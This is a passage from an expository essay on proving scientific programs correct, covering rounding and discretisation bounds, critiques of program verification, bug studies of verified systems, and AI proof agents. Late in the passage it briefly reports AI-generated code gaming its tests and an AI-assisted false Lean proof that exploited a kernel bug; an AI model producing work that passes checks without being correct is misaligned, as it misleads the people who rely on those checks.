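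- the program carries out the floating-point model;
- the floating-point model stays close to the real-valued one, so the rounding error is bounded;
- the real-valued model stays close to the solution of the equation, so the discretisation error is bounded.

Once the first claim holds, the other two combine by simple addition:

|printed − exact| ≤ |printed − scheme| + |scheme − exact|,

where "scheme" is what the difference scheme would give without rounding. For the heated rod on its coarsest grid, the second term on the right is 5.3 degrees, and the first is far below a billionth of a degree.

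The first claim needs expertise in how C handles memory, the second in computer arithmetic, and the third in calculus. Boldo and colleagues suggest that this may be why nobody had published a complete proof of this kind before theirs, since specialists in these areas rarely work together.

### A vibrating string, from the equation to the C program

Their program simulates a string tied down at both ends. If p is the displacement of the string, x the position along it, t the time and c the speed of the waves, the equation is

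∂²p/∂t² = c² ∂²p/∂x².

The program divides the string into intervals of length Δx and time into steps of length Δt. It computes each new displacement from the two previous time steps:

pᵢᵏ⁺¹ = 2pᵢᵏ − pᵢᵏ⁻¹ + a (pᵢ₊₁ᵏ − 2pᵢᵏ + pᵢ₋₁ᵏ), with a = (cΔt/Δx)².

Here i indexes the grid points and k the time steps. The bracket contains the same central difference as in the rod program. The main part of the C code is a few dozen lines long.

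**The program carries out the scheme.** The team wrote the specification into the comments, and a tool called Frama-C turned the code and comments into 149 theorems. If all the theorems are true, the program meets its specification. Safety accounted for 105 of them, for instance that the program never reads outside an array and that no number overflows. The other 44 were about the values the program computes. Automatic provers proved 117 of the theorems, including about 90% of the safety ones but only half of the others. The team proved the remaining 32 by hand in Coq. The most tedious part was showing that storing one displacement leaves all the others unchanged. This has to be proved, even though a human reader takes it for granted, because in C two names can refer to the same piece of memory.

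**The rounding error is bounded.** At each grid point and time step, the program makes a new rounding error of at most 78 × 2⁻⁵², which later steps carry forward. A simple analysis adds up the errors without regard to sign, and its bound grows like 2ᵏ, where k is the number of steps. After a thousand steps the bound would be around 10²⁸⁵, and the program would appear to compute only noise. For this reason, tools based on abstract interpretation were of little help.

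In reality the errors largely compensate for one another because of the minus signs in the scheme. To prove this, the team followed a single error of size 1 and asked what it contributes to each grid point k steps later. Call the sum of these contributions Sₖ. The scheme gives S₀ = 1, S₁ = 2 and Sₖ₊₁ = 2Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁, so Sₖ = k + 1. The contributions are also never negative, so their sizes add up to k + 1 as well. Adding the effects of the errors from all earlier steps gives

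rounding error after k steps ≤ 78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2).

After a thousand steps the bound is about 9 × 10⁻⁹, which is small enough to be useful.

One part of this argument is not machine-checked. The proof that the contributions are never negative uses an inequality about Jacobi polynomials, a family of functions from classical analysis. Proving the inequality in Coq would have taken an immense effort, so the team relied on a proof on paper and entered it into Coq as an axiom.

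**The discretisation error is bounded.** The team proved the textbook claim that the scheme has second-order accuracy. The proof first shows that the scheme is consistent, meaning the exact solution nearly satisfies the difference equations. It then shows that the scheme is stable, meaning it cannot amplify small disturbances without limit. To prove stability, the team defined an energy for the discrete string that stays constant when no outside force acts. The argument requires cΔt/Δx to stay below 1 by some fixed margin, so a wave must travel less than one grid interval per time step. The discretisation error obeys the same scheme as the string, with the exact solution's small mismatch in the difference equations acting as an outside force, so stability keeps the error small.

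This theorem shows that the program is second-order accurate on every sufficiently fine grid that satisfies the condition on the time step, whereas a convergence test on three grids can only provide evidence of this. The theorem requires a smooth solution, so it does not apply to a string plucked into a sharp corner.

The formal proof also exposed a gap in the usual argument. Textbooks give the error as O(Δx²), meaning at most some constant times Δx² when Δx is small. This can mean that each point of the string has its own constant, or that one constant works for the whole string. Boldo and colleagues found that people writing proofs on paper switch between these two meanings without noticing that they may differ. The two are equivalent for a string of finite length, but in general the existence of a single constant needs a separate proof.

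Together, the bounds have the form

total error ≤ C₁ (Δx² + Δt²) + C₂ / Δt².

A finer grid reduces the first term but increases the second, the same trade-off that limited the rod program. The team could extract the value of C₁ automatically from the Coq proof, whereas a proof on paper usually leaves such constants unspecified. In their test, the string starts with a hump of height 1. On the best possible grid, the proved bound is about 0.02, so the theorem cannot guarantee four correct digits, although the actual error is roughly a million times smaller than the bound.

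The finished proof has more than 18,000 lines of Coq. The 2011 version assumed the inequality about Jacobi polynomials, the existence and smoothness of the solution, and a technical point about derivatives. Later work left the inequality as the only special axiom.

### Reusable bounds on rounding

The string argument works only for that scheme. Many scientific programs spend much of their time on a few standard operations, so a bound proved for one of these operations can be reused in many programs. The simplest important operation is the dot product, x·y = x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ.

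The usual analysis assumes that each floating-point operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size. The number u is the unit roundoff. It is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, in single precision, and 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, in the 16-bit format called half precision. The product x₁y₁ goes through one rounding when the program computes it and up to n − 1 more while the program adds the other products to it. It therefore ends up multiplied by as many as n factors of the form 1 + δ, and the other products by no more than that. Together, n such factors can change a number by a proportion of at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. When nu is less than 1, this is no larger than a simpler expression called γₙ, which gives the standard bound:

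|computed − x·y| ≤ γₙ |x|·|y|, with γₙ = nu / (1 − nu).

Here |x|·|y| is the dot product with all the minus signs removed. If all the products are positive, γₙ bounds the relative error. But if positive and negative products nearly cancel, the exact answer is much smaller than |x|·|y|, so the relative error can be far larger than γₙ.

| n | γₙ, single precision | γₙ, half precision | (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, half precision |
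|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000006 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 2,048 | 0.00012 | no bound | 1.72 |

A program that always printed zero would have an error of exactly |x·y|, which is never more than |x|·|y|, so a bound with a factor of 0.95 guarantees hardly more accuracy than printing zero. At n = 2,048 in half precision, nu equals 1, so the denominator is zero and the bound is undefined.

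The answer can still be accurate when the bound no longer holds. If x and y each consist of 2,048 ones, a half-precision program that adds the products in order gets exactly 2,048. With 4,096 ones, it also gets 2,048, which is half the correct answer. Half precision cannot represent 2,049, so each further addition of 1 rounds back to 2,048.

*LAProof*, by Kellison, Appel and colleagues, proves a version of this bound in Coq, along with similar bounds for matrix operations. They keep the expression (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is defined for every n, although in half precision it exceeds 1 from n = 1,420 onwards. They also add a small term for underflow, which happens when a result is too close to zero to be stored with full precision. The theorem assumes that nothing overflows, and users have to prove this separately. For matrix–vector products in double precision, one of the library's theorems rules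 out overflow for rows of up to a million entries, as long as every number is smaller than about 10¹⁵¹. Half precision overflows at much smaller values, since its largest number is 65,504.

The library can also connect an error bound to C code. Kellison and colleagues verified a C function that multiplies a sparse matrix (one whose entries are mostly zero) by a vector. They proved that the function performs exactly the operations of their floating-point model, then combined that proof with the error bound to get a theorem about the C function. This covers the first two of the three claims, and anyone who uses the function in a simulation still has to prove the third. Version 2.0 of the library also covers C programs for dense matrices, according to its Rocq package page. In *Formal Verification of COO to CSR Sparse Matrix Conversion* (2025), Appel verified a C program that converts matrices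 into the compressed format that sparse multiplication functions use.

Programs that repeatedly improve a guess need one more proof, because they can stop too early. The string program has no such iterative error because it computes each time step directly, but a large version of the rod program might. Tekriwal, Appel and colleagues proved the correctness, accuracy and convergence of the Jacobi method, a standard iterative way to solve large systems of equations.

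For formulas that no library covers, VCFloat2 automates most of the rounding analysis. Appel and Kellison demonstrate it on one step in the simulation of an oscillator:

x + h (v + (h/2)(3 − x)), with h = 1/32, 2 ≤ x ≤ 4 and −2 ≤ v ≤ 2.

VCFloat2 can prove a tighter bound than an analysis that allows for a rounding error in every operation, because several of these operations are exact or almost exact. Multiplying by h or h/2 only changes the exponent, since both are powers of two. Subtracting two positive floating-point numbers is exact if neither is more than twice the other, which applies to 3 − x. Apart from negligible underflow terms, the error comes only from the two additions, which in single precision contribute at most 2⁻²⁴ × (4 + 2/32 + 2/32), or about one part in 4.07 million. VCFloat2 proves that the error is below 1/4,000,000, and Coq checks the proof. The result holds only for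 the stated ranges of x and v, so a proof about the whole simulation must also show that x and v stay within them.

All these bounds depend on how the arithmetic rounds. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026), a Lean library released in September 2026, gives an example in a 24-bit format with 16 significant bits. Take the expression ax + b with a = 1 + 2⁻⁹, x = 1 − 2⁻⁹ and b = −1. The exact answer is −2⁻¹⁸. If a program rounds the product before adding b, 1 − 2⁻¹⁸ becomes 1 and the program returns zero. The fused multiply-add operation on many processors rounds only once, after the addition, and returns −2⁻¹⁸. Both programs implement the same formula, so a specification that contains only the formula does not distinguish them.

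FloatLib defines what each operation should return, including in exceptional cases such as infinities, and supplies several fast implementations, each with a proof that it returns the specified result on every input. Further theorems show when this result is the correctly rounded real answer, as the dot-product bound assumes. The arithmetic runs in software, so the proofs do not cover a processor's floating-point circuits. George and colleagues also compared their binary arithmetic with an independent test suite on more than 102 million cases and found no differences. Such a test is still useful after a proof because it can show that the definition is wrong.

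Definitions do contain mistakes. In *FLoPS*, Chang, Park and Lim (2026) wrote a Lean model of a draft standard for very small number formats, intended for machine learning. While writing it, they found several errors in the draft, which the standards group has since fixed. They also found that a known property of one algorithm for splitting numbers fails in formats with only one bit of precision. Most earlier work had assumed a reasonably large precision.

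Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a Lean library that does, on a much larger scale, what LAProof began in Coq. In the Lean library, the error bound for multiplying two matrices builds on the bound for multiplying a matrix by a vector, which builds on the dot-product bound. The library so far assumes that no operation overflows or underflows. Fountoulakis and colleagues leave the connection to concrete arithmetic for future work, and libraries like FloatLib could help supply it.

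### A molecular energy calculation in Lean

Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs*, took a different route. Their program, LeanLJ, is written in Lean itself, so there is no separate C program to connect with the proof. It computes the energy of a collection of particles, a basic step in simulating fluids. Two particles at distance r have the Lennard-Jones energy

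V(r) = 4ε [(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶] for r ≤ r_c, and 0 beyond,

where ε sets the strength of the attraction, σ the size of the particles, and r_c a cut-off that saves computing time. The particles sit in a cubic box of side L, surrounded by identical copies of itself, and each particle interacts only with the nearest copy of every other.

Simulation programs save time in this calculation by computing (σ/r)³ once and squaring it twice. Ugwuanyi and colleagues proved that this always gives the same energy as the textbook formula. To find the nearest copy, the program replaces each coordinate difference d with d − L · round(d/L), and they proved that the result lies between −L/2 and L/2. They also proved that the correction for particles beyond the cut-off follows from the integral that defines it.

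They also proved that the program's list of pairs has n(n − 1)/2 entries for n particles, which is 435 for 30 particles. A list that contained the same pair 435 times would also satisfy this theorem, but the function that builds the list is only a few lines long and easy to check by eye.

These theorems are about real numbers, which have infinitely many digits, so Lean cannot run a program on them. It can run programs on floating-point numbers, but they break many ordinary laws of algebra. LeanLJ therefore defines each function once, for any number type that supports the operations it needs, such as addition, multiplication, comparison, square roots and rounding to whole numbers. Ugwuanyi and colleagues use this definition with real numbers to prove theorems and with floating-point numbers to run the program. Because both use the same formula, there is no risk of an error, such as a dropped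 minus sign, when copying it from the proof into the program.

The theorems, however, do not carry over to floating-point numbers. LeanLJ does not bound the rounding error, which the paper deliberately leaves aside on the grounds that it is usually insignificant in molecular simulations. Of the three claims, LeanLJ proves only that its formulas are right in exact arithmetic. The discretisation claim does not arise, because the program does not solve a differential equation.

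The team compared the program with reference values from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for systems of 30, 200, 400 and 800 particles, and the results agreed in every digit that NIST gives. For 800 particles, for example, both give an energy of −4,351.5 in the standard units. Ugwuanyi and colleagues base their confidence on the theorems, not on this agreement, and they call LeanLJ a more reliable benchmark than NIST's for the parts it covers. That seems fair for the formulas, but the agreement with NIST is their only evidence that rounding is not a problem.

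Tests against known values also caught a mistake that the proofs missed. An early version of the program failed to read all the atoms from the input file, so it computed a wrong energy. All the theorems were still true, since they only describe what the functions do with the atoms they receive.

Ugwuanyi and colleagues list five things that could still be wrong. The first is the foundation of Lean itself, on which its whole mathematical library rests. The second is the link between operations on real numbers and those on floating-point numbers, which Lean does not check. Lean would not detect it if one version rounded 0.5 up and the other rounded it down. That mismatch would be harmless in the distance formula, because L/2 and −L/2 have the same square, but linking "round" to "round down" would not be. Third, a programmer may run the wrong version of a function. The team sometimes mistakenly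 called floating-point versions they had written for illustration, so the proofs had no formal connection to the code that ran. Fourth, the input may be wrong because of a file-reading error or because a user types in the wrong σ. The fifth is the operating system. Rounding could also make the results wrong.

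## What does a proof about a program leave unproved?

Every proof takes some things for granted, so every proved program has a list of possible errors like LeanLJ's. The things a proof takes for granted are called its trusted base, which usually includes the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and the specification. Since the 1970s, critics have argued that program proofs therefore have little practical value. They made their three best-known arguments before anyone had verified much real software, but we can now test those arguments against studies of bugs in verified software.

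### Who reads a 20,000-line proof?

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. After a mathematician writes a proof, they explain it to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This process exposes mistakes, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

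De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs get no such scrutiny, because they are long and shallow and nobody would want to explain one to a friend. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof. Since no one would read the proof, the programmer could only believe it blindly or not at all. De Millo and colleagues also expected real software to be too large and to change too often for proofs to keep up, and predicted that the verifier would never accept a real-life program.

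Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program proofs, had already answered a 1977 version of the paper in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He objected that researchers did discuss one another's program proofs, and that finding theorems with short proofs is part of a mathematician's job. He also dismissed the paper's figure of 66 lines of proof per line of program as a caricature. That figure now looks low for some programs. The proof about the vibrating string has more than 18,000 lines for a few dozen lines of central C code, although much of the proof concerns the wave equation and would be needed whatever language the program was written in.

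Proof assistants supplied a better answer, because a computer checks every step of the proof. People don't have to read the 18,000 lines, only the theorem, its assumptions and the definitions it uses. They do have to trust the checker, which De Millo and colleagues would have called blind faith. But a widely used checker gets much the same scrutiny as a widely used theorem, since everyone who relies on it might run into its mistakes.

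The prediction about real software was wrong. *seL4* reports a machine-checked proof for an operating-system kernel (the core of the system) with 8,700 lines of C. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) surveys verified systems already in practical use.

One of the paper's warnings has held up better. People who believe a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified. A scientist would make the same mistake by dropping the residual check from a simulation because someone had proved the solver correct.

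### Programs and machines

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer objected that a proof can't guarantee what a piece of hardware will do, a problem that better proof assistants can't solve. His paper *Program verification* distinguishes algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make things happen in a physical machine. A theorem can establish only what follows from a set of definitions. Even if someone proves that the rod program's temperatures always satisfy the difference equations, a failing memory chip can still make it print wrong values.

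Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, replies that Fetzer confused programs with code. In Hähnle's terms, a "program" is a mathematical object with an exact meaning, while "code" is what executes on a machine (a narrower sense than in "scientific code"). Hähnle agrees that nobody can prove code correct, since that would mean formalising everything down to the physics of transistors, but this does not rule out proving a program correct.

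The disagreement is partly about words. Hähnle uses "program" for roughly what Fetzer calls an algorithm, and in a later online post Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. On the other side, *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter of protest, denied that verification had ever aimed at an absolute guarantee. Both sides could therefore accept that a proof covers the program, and that only experience can show how often the running code departs from that program.

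Hähnle thinks this is rare, because compiling and loading a program introduce very few errors and computers correct many faults in memory and communication. A larger gap can arise earlier, when someone chooses a mathematical description of the program. The limited size of a computer's integers, which spoiled the specification of the squaring function, also makes proofs hard, so most verification tools let users reason as if integers had no size limit. The proof then applies to the running code only if no integer gets too large. A commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a 2026 blog post, recommends writing software in the proof assistant's own language, which would leave the compiler as the only possible source of such a gap. That is too optimistic for numerical work, since LeanLJ was written this way and still has a gap between real and floating-point numbers.

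Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, points out that physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models and use them to predict what real objects will do. In Paulson's view, Fetzer's argument refutes only the belief that proofs make testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4 don't hold that belief, and they still test the kernel's speed, the parts that the proof assumes are correct, and the configurations it does not cover. They even test functions that have been proved correct, to confirm that these do what the designers intended.

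### The missing moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected from the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

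In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asks whether a proof of the warning program would have prevented the false alarm. It probably would not have, because the program did what its designers' model of the world required, and that model did not include the moon. A specification based on the same model would also have omitted the moon, so the proof would have succeeded. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to describe such proofs as showing "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions, rather than "correctness". Running a simulation doesn't show that the model matches the world either, because the simulation also rests on a model.

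Specifications can go wrong in simpler ways too. Smith considers a factoring program specified to find numbers A and B such that A × B = C. If C is 14, a program that answers 1 and 14 meets the specification. Requiring that neither number be 1 still allows −1 and −14. When a proof fails, people tend to adjust the program, the specification or both until they match. De Millo and colleagues objected that the two are then no longer independent checks on each other.

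Smith's critics have no good defence of the word "correctness" here, and would do better to dispute how much his point matters. Smith accepts that attempting a proof is very useful, because it forces people to state their model completely and exposes many bugs. For safety-critical systems the gap seems to matter a great deal. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Scientific code is somewhat different, because the specification of a numerical routine can be a short equation that many people have checked, while Hatton's studies found plenty of faults in the programs themselves. A proof can remove those faults, but it cannot show that the equation fits the real rod.

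### Where the bugs were

Two studies looked for bugs in software that came with machine-checked proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent when messages go missing or a machine crashes. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested eleven compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of the C program.

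| Where the bugs lay | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Specification or formal model | 2 | 2 |
| Unproved code around the proved part | 11 | 6 |
| Verification tools | 3 | not studied |
| Proved part | 0 | 0 |

The eleven bugs in the distributed systems were in or around the shim layer, the thin layer of code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer, for example, treated each read from the network as a complete request, so the server crashed when only part of a request had arrived. The shim layer also erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. Two of the three bugs in the verification tools could make them accept an incorrect program.

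One of the specification bugs closely resembles Smith's factoring example. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and users expect the system to carry it out only once. IronFleet handled duplicates correctly, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the property they had set out to prove.

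One crash did happen inside proved code, although the bug count for that part is zero. When a Verdi machine had been offline for more than 500,000 requests, the function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping the machine catch up. A tool had translated this function from proved Coq code. The proof covered what the function returns but not how much memory it needs, so the crash did not contradict any theorem. Fonseca and colleagues count it among the eleven, as a bug in the software that runs the program.

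Still, the researchers spent more than eight months on the study, searched specifically for protocol bugs and found none, while mature systems without proofs have many. Protocols are the most difficult part of a distributed system, so this is good evidence that the proofs worked. But the study covered only three research prototypes, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in places such as the operating system.

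For the compiler study, which is larger, Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, which should match. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning. Hähnle's claim that compiling introduces very few errors therefore needs to be qualified, although the rate was low. The newest version they tested of GCC, a standard free compiler, went wrong on about one in 20,000 of the random programs.

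The proof did not yet cover CompCert's front end, which reads the C program, and all six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were there. One made it treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. The other two bugs in the table came from its formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the size limit on part of an instruction. As a result, CompCert produced instructions with numbers too large to fit, and the next tool in the chain rejected them. Yang and colleagues also found a few crashes but do not say which part of CompCert they came from. Other compilers had many bugs in the middle stages, where they rearrange a program to make it faster. CompCert had proofs for these stages, and about six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong code in its newest version.

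Those six years of testing are weak evidence about the floating-point arithmetic that most simulations depend on, because Csmith does not generate it. Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later described two ways to gain confidence in CompCert: checking details such as its formal descriptions of C and of the processor, and continuing to compare its results with those of other compilers.

### When the proof checker is wrong

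The proof checker itself can have a bug, as Lean's did in July 2026. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which an AI had helped to produce. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel, the small part of Lean that does the final check on every proof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows in Lean. The developers released a fix an hour after that report.

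Such a bug could also affect security certification. Openwall (2026) carries a security advisory about a Lean flaw fixed in the same week. According to the advisory, the highest assurance level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that the implementation matches its specification. If a developer used Lean for this, a flaw in the kernel could cause Lean to accept a false proof.

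The bug does not mean that earlier Lean proofs are wrong, and anyone can recheck them with the repaired kernel. Strangers found the error and reduced it to a few lines, so the social process that De Millo and colleagues described was at work on the checker too. However, AI systems can search for anything that a checker will accept, much as the agents in the GPU competition found GPU code that passed its tests. They may therefore soon expose bugs that a person would be unlikely to hit by accident.

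In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a bogus Lean proof of a true theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem, to demonstrate another weakness. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the proof used native_decide, a feature that adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem printed the three standard axioms and a fourth that came from native_decide, so a reader who knew what to look for could see the extra assumption.

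If everything in the trusted base is as assumed, a proof therefore guarantees that the theorem holds for every input the specification allows, including inputs nobody thought to test. People can list the parts of the trusted base, test them and sometimes prove them too. Partly because of the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended its proof to cover some of the trickiest parts of the front end. The original seL4 proof assumed a correct compiler, but in 2021 Heiser, a member of the seL4 team, announced a verification for RISC-V processors that reached the binary code, which the processor executes. Independently written checkers can reduce the reliance on Lean's kernel. The specification can be made shorter and easier to read, but it always stays in the trusted base, because a proof needs a statement to prove.

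## Why do few scientists prove their code correct, and is AI changing that?

Formal verification is routine in some industries. Airbus uses Astrée, a tool based on abstract interpretation, to prove that the 132,000-line flight-control program of its A340 is free of runtime errors such as division by zero. Imbert and Ardourel also give examples closer to science. The US Army Corps of Engineers simulates coastal flooding on a mesh of about 1.2 million elements and uses formal tools to check that the mesh is properly connected. The University of Washington used similar tools to find several safety-critical flaws in a neutron radiotherapy system.

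Most scientists do not prove their code correct. Imbert and Ardourel concluded in 2022 that formal methods suit only certain kinds of work, and would not come into general use "absent significant changes" in how versatile and easy to use they are. AI systems that write proofs might be such a change.

### Why scientists do without proofs

Imbert and Ardourel describe five main obstacles:

- A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. No formal method can show that the specification captures what the scientist wanted, as Smith had argued about the missing moon.
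- Many questions about programs are undecidable, so no tool can answer them for every program.
- No tool does everything. Each one checks certain properties of programs in certain languages, and the tools for Python and Matlab are less developed than those for C and Java.
- Proofs take a lot of time and need skills that few scientists have. Because there is no general tool, learning one is not enough.
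- Research code is often exploratory. Scientists write it to understand a new problem, so they can't say in advance exactly what it should do.

A scientist working alone also has no colleagues who know the tools, and journals and funders reward quick results more than good code. In a 2010 textbook quoted by Imbert and Ardourel, Oberkampf and Roy, leading figures in verification and validation, advise against formal methods for scientific software because they are expensive and scale poorly to large programs.

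Proving code correct is easier to justify when a large community studies standard questions, reuses the same code for years and can pay specialists to verify it. It is also easier to justify when an error would have very serious consequences, or when a team has a single slot on a supercomputer and can't repeat a failed run. Most research doesn't meet these conditions, and Imbert and Ardourel doubt that it ever will, because science will always involve exploration and uneven funding.

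They conclude that computational science has no single standard of verification. One team may need a machine-checked proof, while another in the same field can reasonably rely on convergence tests and a second program. In their view, the teams differ in their norms for what counts as good evidence that code works, as well as in their tools. This difference in norms affects who writes the code, what skills the team needs and which errors may remain. So they warn philosophers against making general claims about whether scientific code can be verified without describing the work those claims apply to.

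This argument justifies leaving out a proof only when easier checks give enough confidence. Many scientists seem to leave out those checks too, since none of the 32 papers Thimbleby examined offered evidence of proper testing.

### What did modellers mean by "formal"?

Imbert and Ardourel take their figures on the actual use of verification methods from a survey by Padilla, Gore and colleagues (2017), *Observations on the Practice and Profession of Modeling and Simulation*. The respondents worked in universities, companies and government. For verifying simulations, 35.8% chose trial and error, 21.2% formal methods and 19.9% visualisation. These percentages match 54, 32 and 30 of the survey's 151 model builders. Formal methods were most popular in defence (43.5%) and health care (41.6%). They were much less popular (13.2%) among people who build agent-based models, which simulate many interacting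 individuals.

Probably fewer than one modeller in five was proving theorems about code or searching every state it could reach. Two of the survey's authors had already argued in *The need for usable formal methods in verification and validation* (2013) that practitioners rarely use formal methods. The survey's abstract reports an "over-reliance on informal methods". Three of the survey's authors also co-wrote *A content analysis-based approach to explore simulation verification* (Lynch, Diallo and colleagues, 2020), which states that most of the survey's respondents chose informal verification.

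Some respondents probably took "formal" to mean thorough and documented, which would be a natural reading in defence, where a model may need official accreditation. The researchers seem to have meant it strictly, since the 2013 paper proposes model checking. The true share is therefore probably well below 21.2%. Imbert and Ardourel also take the survey as a sign that the use of formal methods is expanding, but one survey can't show a trend.

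Lynch and colleagues found little sign of verification of any kind. Only 17% of 20,315 papers from simulation journals and conferences contained the word "verification". Their review of earlier surveys found much the same reasons for this as Imbert and Ardourel give: researchers are short of time, structured techniques are hard to learn, the benefits are unclear, and researchers don't know the techniques used in other fields.

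### The cost of finding a proof

The effort needed to write proofs has changed the most since 2022, as AI results on AlgoVeri illustrate. AlgoVeri is a set of 77 classical algorithm problems with matching specifications in three verification languages, Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to automatic solvers, whereas a Lean user has to construct the proof. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (March 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of the problems in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The paper's own system reached 62.3% in Lean.

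*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October an Amazon system called EasyProver had settled all 77 problems in Lean, by proving either the statement or its negation. EasyProver runs on Anthropic's Fable 5 model with no further training. An agent working on a proof can start other agents to try different strategies or to prove smaller lemmas, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 of them. No agent can change the statement, and Lean checks the final proof. Of 600 proof obligations from industrial software, EasyProver proved 588 and refuted nine, whereas earlier specialised provers had managed 3% at best.

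Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test. AI agents wrote Rust programs to solve programming puzzles, and a tool translated them into Lean, keeping their loops and fixed-size integers. A prover has to show, for example, that no addition overflows and that no index falls outside its array. Given half an hour for each statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. Its success rate was 66.7% on easy puzzles and 37.6% on hard ones. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since an AI wrote them too.

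Whether a program is correct is undecidable in general, so no method, with or without AI, can settle the question for every program. A prover that succeeds on most of the programs people actually write would be enough for science. The harder practical problem was the labour of writing proofs, and AI agents now do much of that work.

AI agents have begun to write proofs for numerical analysis as well. Working through textbooks, they write the statements and proofs in the Verified Scientific Computing Library (VSCL), a Lean library that Fountoulakis and colleagues are building. In November 2026 it had about 1.7 million lines, with some 48,000 theorems and lemmas, compared with 18,000 lines for the proof about the vibrating string. The library covers material from all 28 chapters of Nicholas Higham's *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*, a standard work on rounding errors, and parts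 of other books on simulation methods, probability and optimisation.

Formalising material from one book takes months of continuous use of AI models. The team pays $1,200 a month for six subscriptions. Paying by usage would cost far more, since one 13-hour run came to about $1,300, or about $70,000 a month at that rate. Cheaper models may reduce the cost. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash formalised the opening parts of a probability textbook for $4.24, compared with an estimated $26.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, but it took two and a half times as long and left one claim unproved. Neither figure includes the human work of preparing the task, researching the specification and auditing the result.

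Fountoulakis and colleagues tested whether the library makes new proofs easier, using 60 statements from 54 research papers on numerical analysis. A coding agent tried to prove each statement three times with access to VSCL and three times without. All 360 attempts produced proofs that passed the checks. The table shows how access changed the average cost, depending on how many of the library's substantial results could help with the proof.

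| Useful results in VSCL | Statements | Time | Text processed by the model | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | +2.6% | +10.5% | +1.8% |
| One | 20 | −56.8% | −38.8% | −41.7% |
| Two or more | 10 | −61.8% | −56.7% | −59.1% |

The library saved the agent a lot of effort when it contained a useful result, but the agent wasted some effort searching it when it didn't. The team chose papers on topics that Higham's book covers, so the savings would probably be smaller on a typical set of papers, where more statements have no useful result in the library.

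The success rate is more relevant to Imbert and Ardourel's argument than the savings are. The agent proved every statement from recent research even without the library, so for results like these the shortage of people who can write Lean proofs is no longer a serious obstacle. However, the agent received each statement already written in Lean, along with the definitions it needed, so the experiment did not measure the effort of finding the right statement to prove.

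### Versatility

Proof assistants can handle a wide range of problems, but scientists needed several specialised tools, partly because those tools automated more of the proof. If an AI agent can write the proofs, scientists can use one proof assistant instead of learning several specialised tools.

The connection between the proof assistant and the code that scientists run now limits versatility. Ganguly and colleagues tested and translated 2,045 of the 2,356 puzzle solutions they attempted, but they had already excluded programs that use common features such as hash tables. Most of the solutions work with integers, and only a small subset use floating-point numbers. A physicist with a large Fortran program would need a translator that covers far more.

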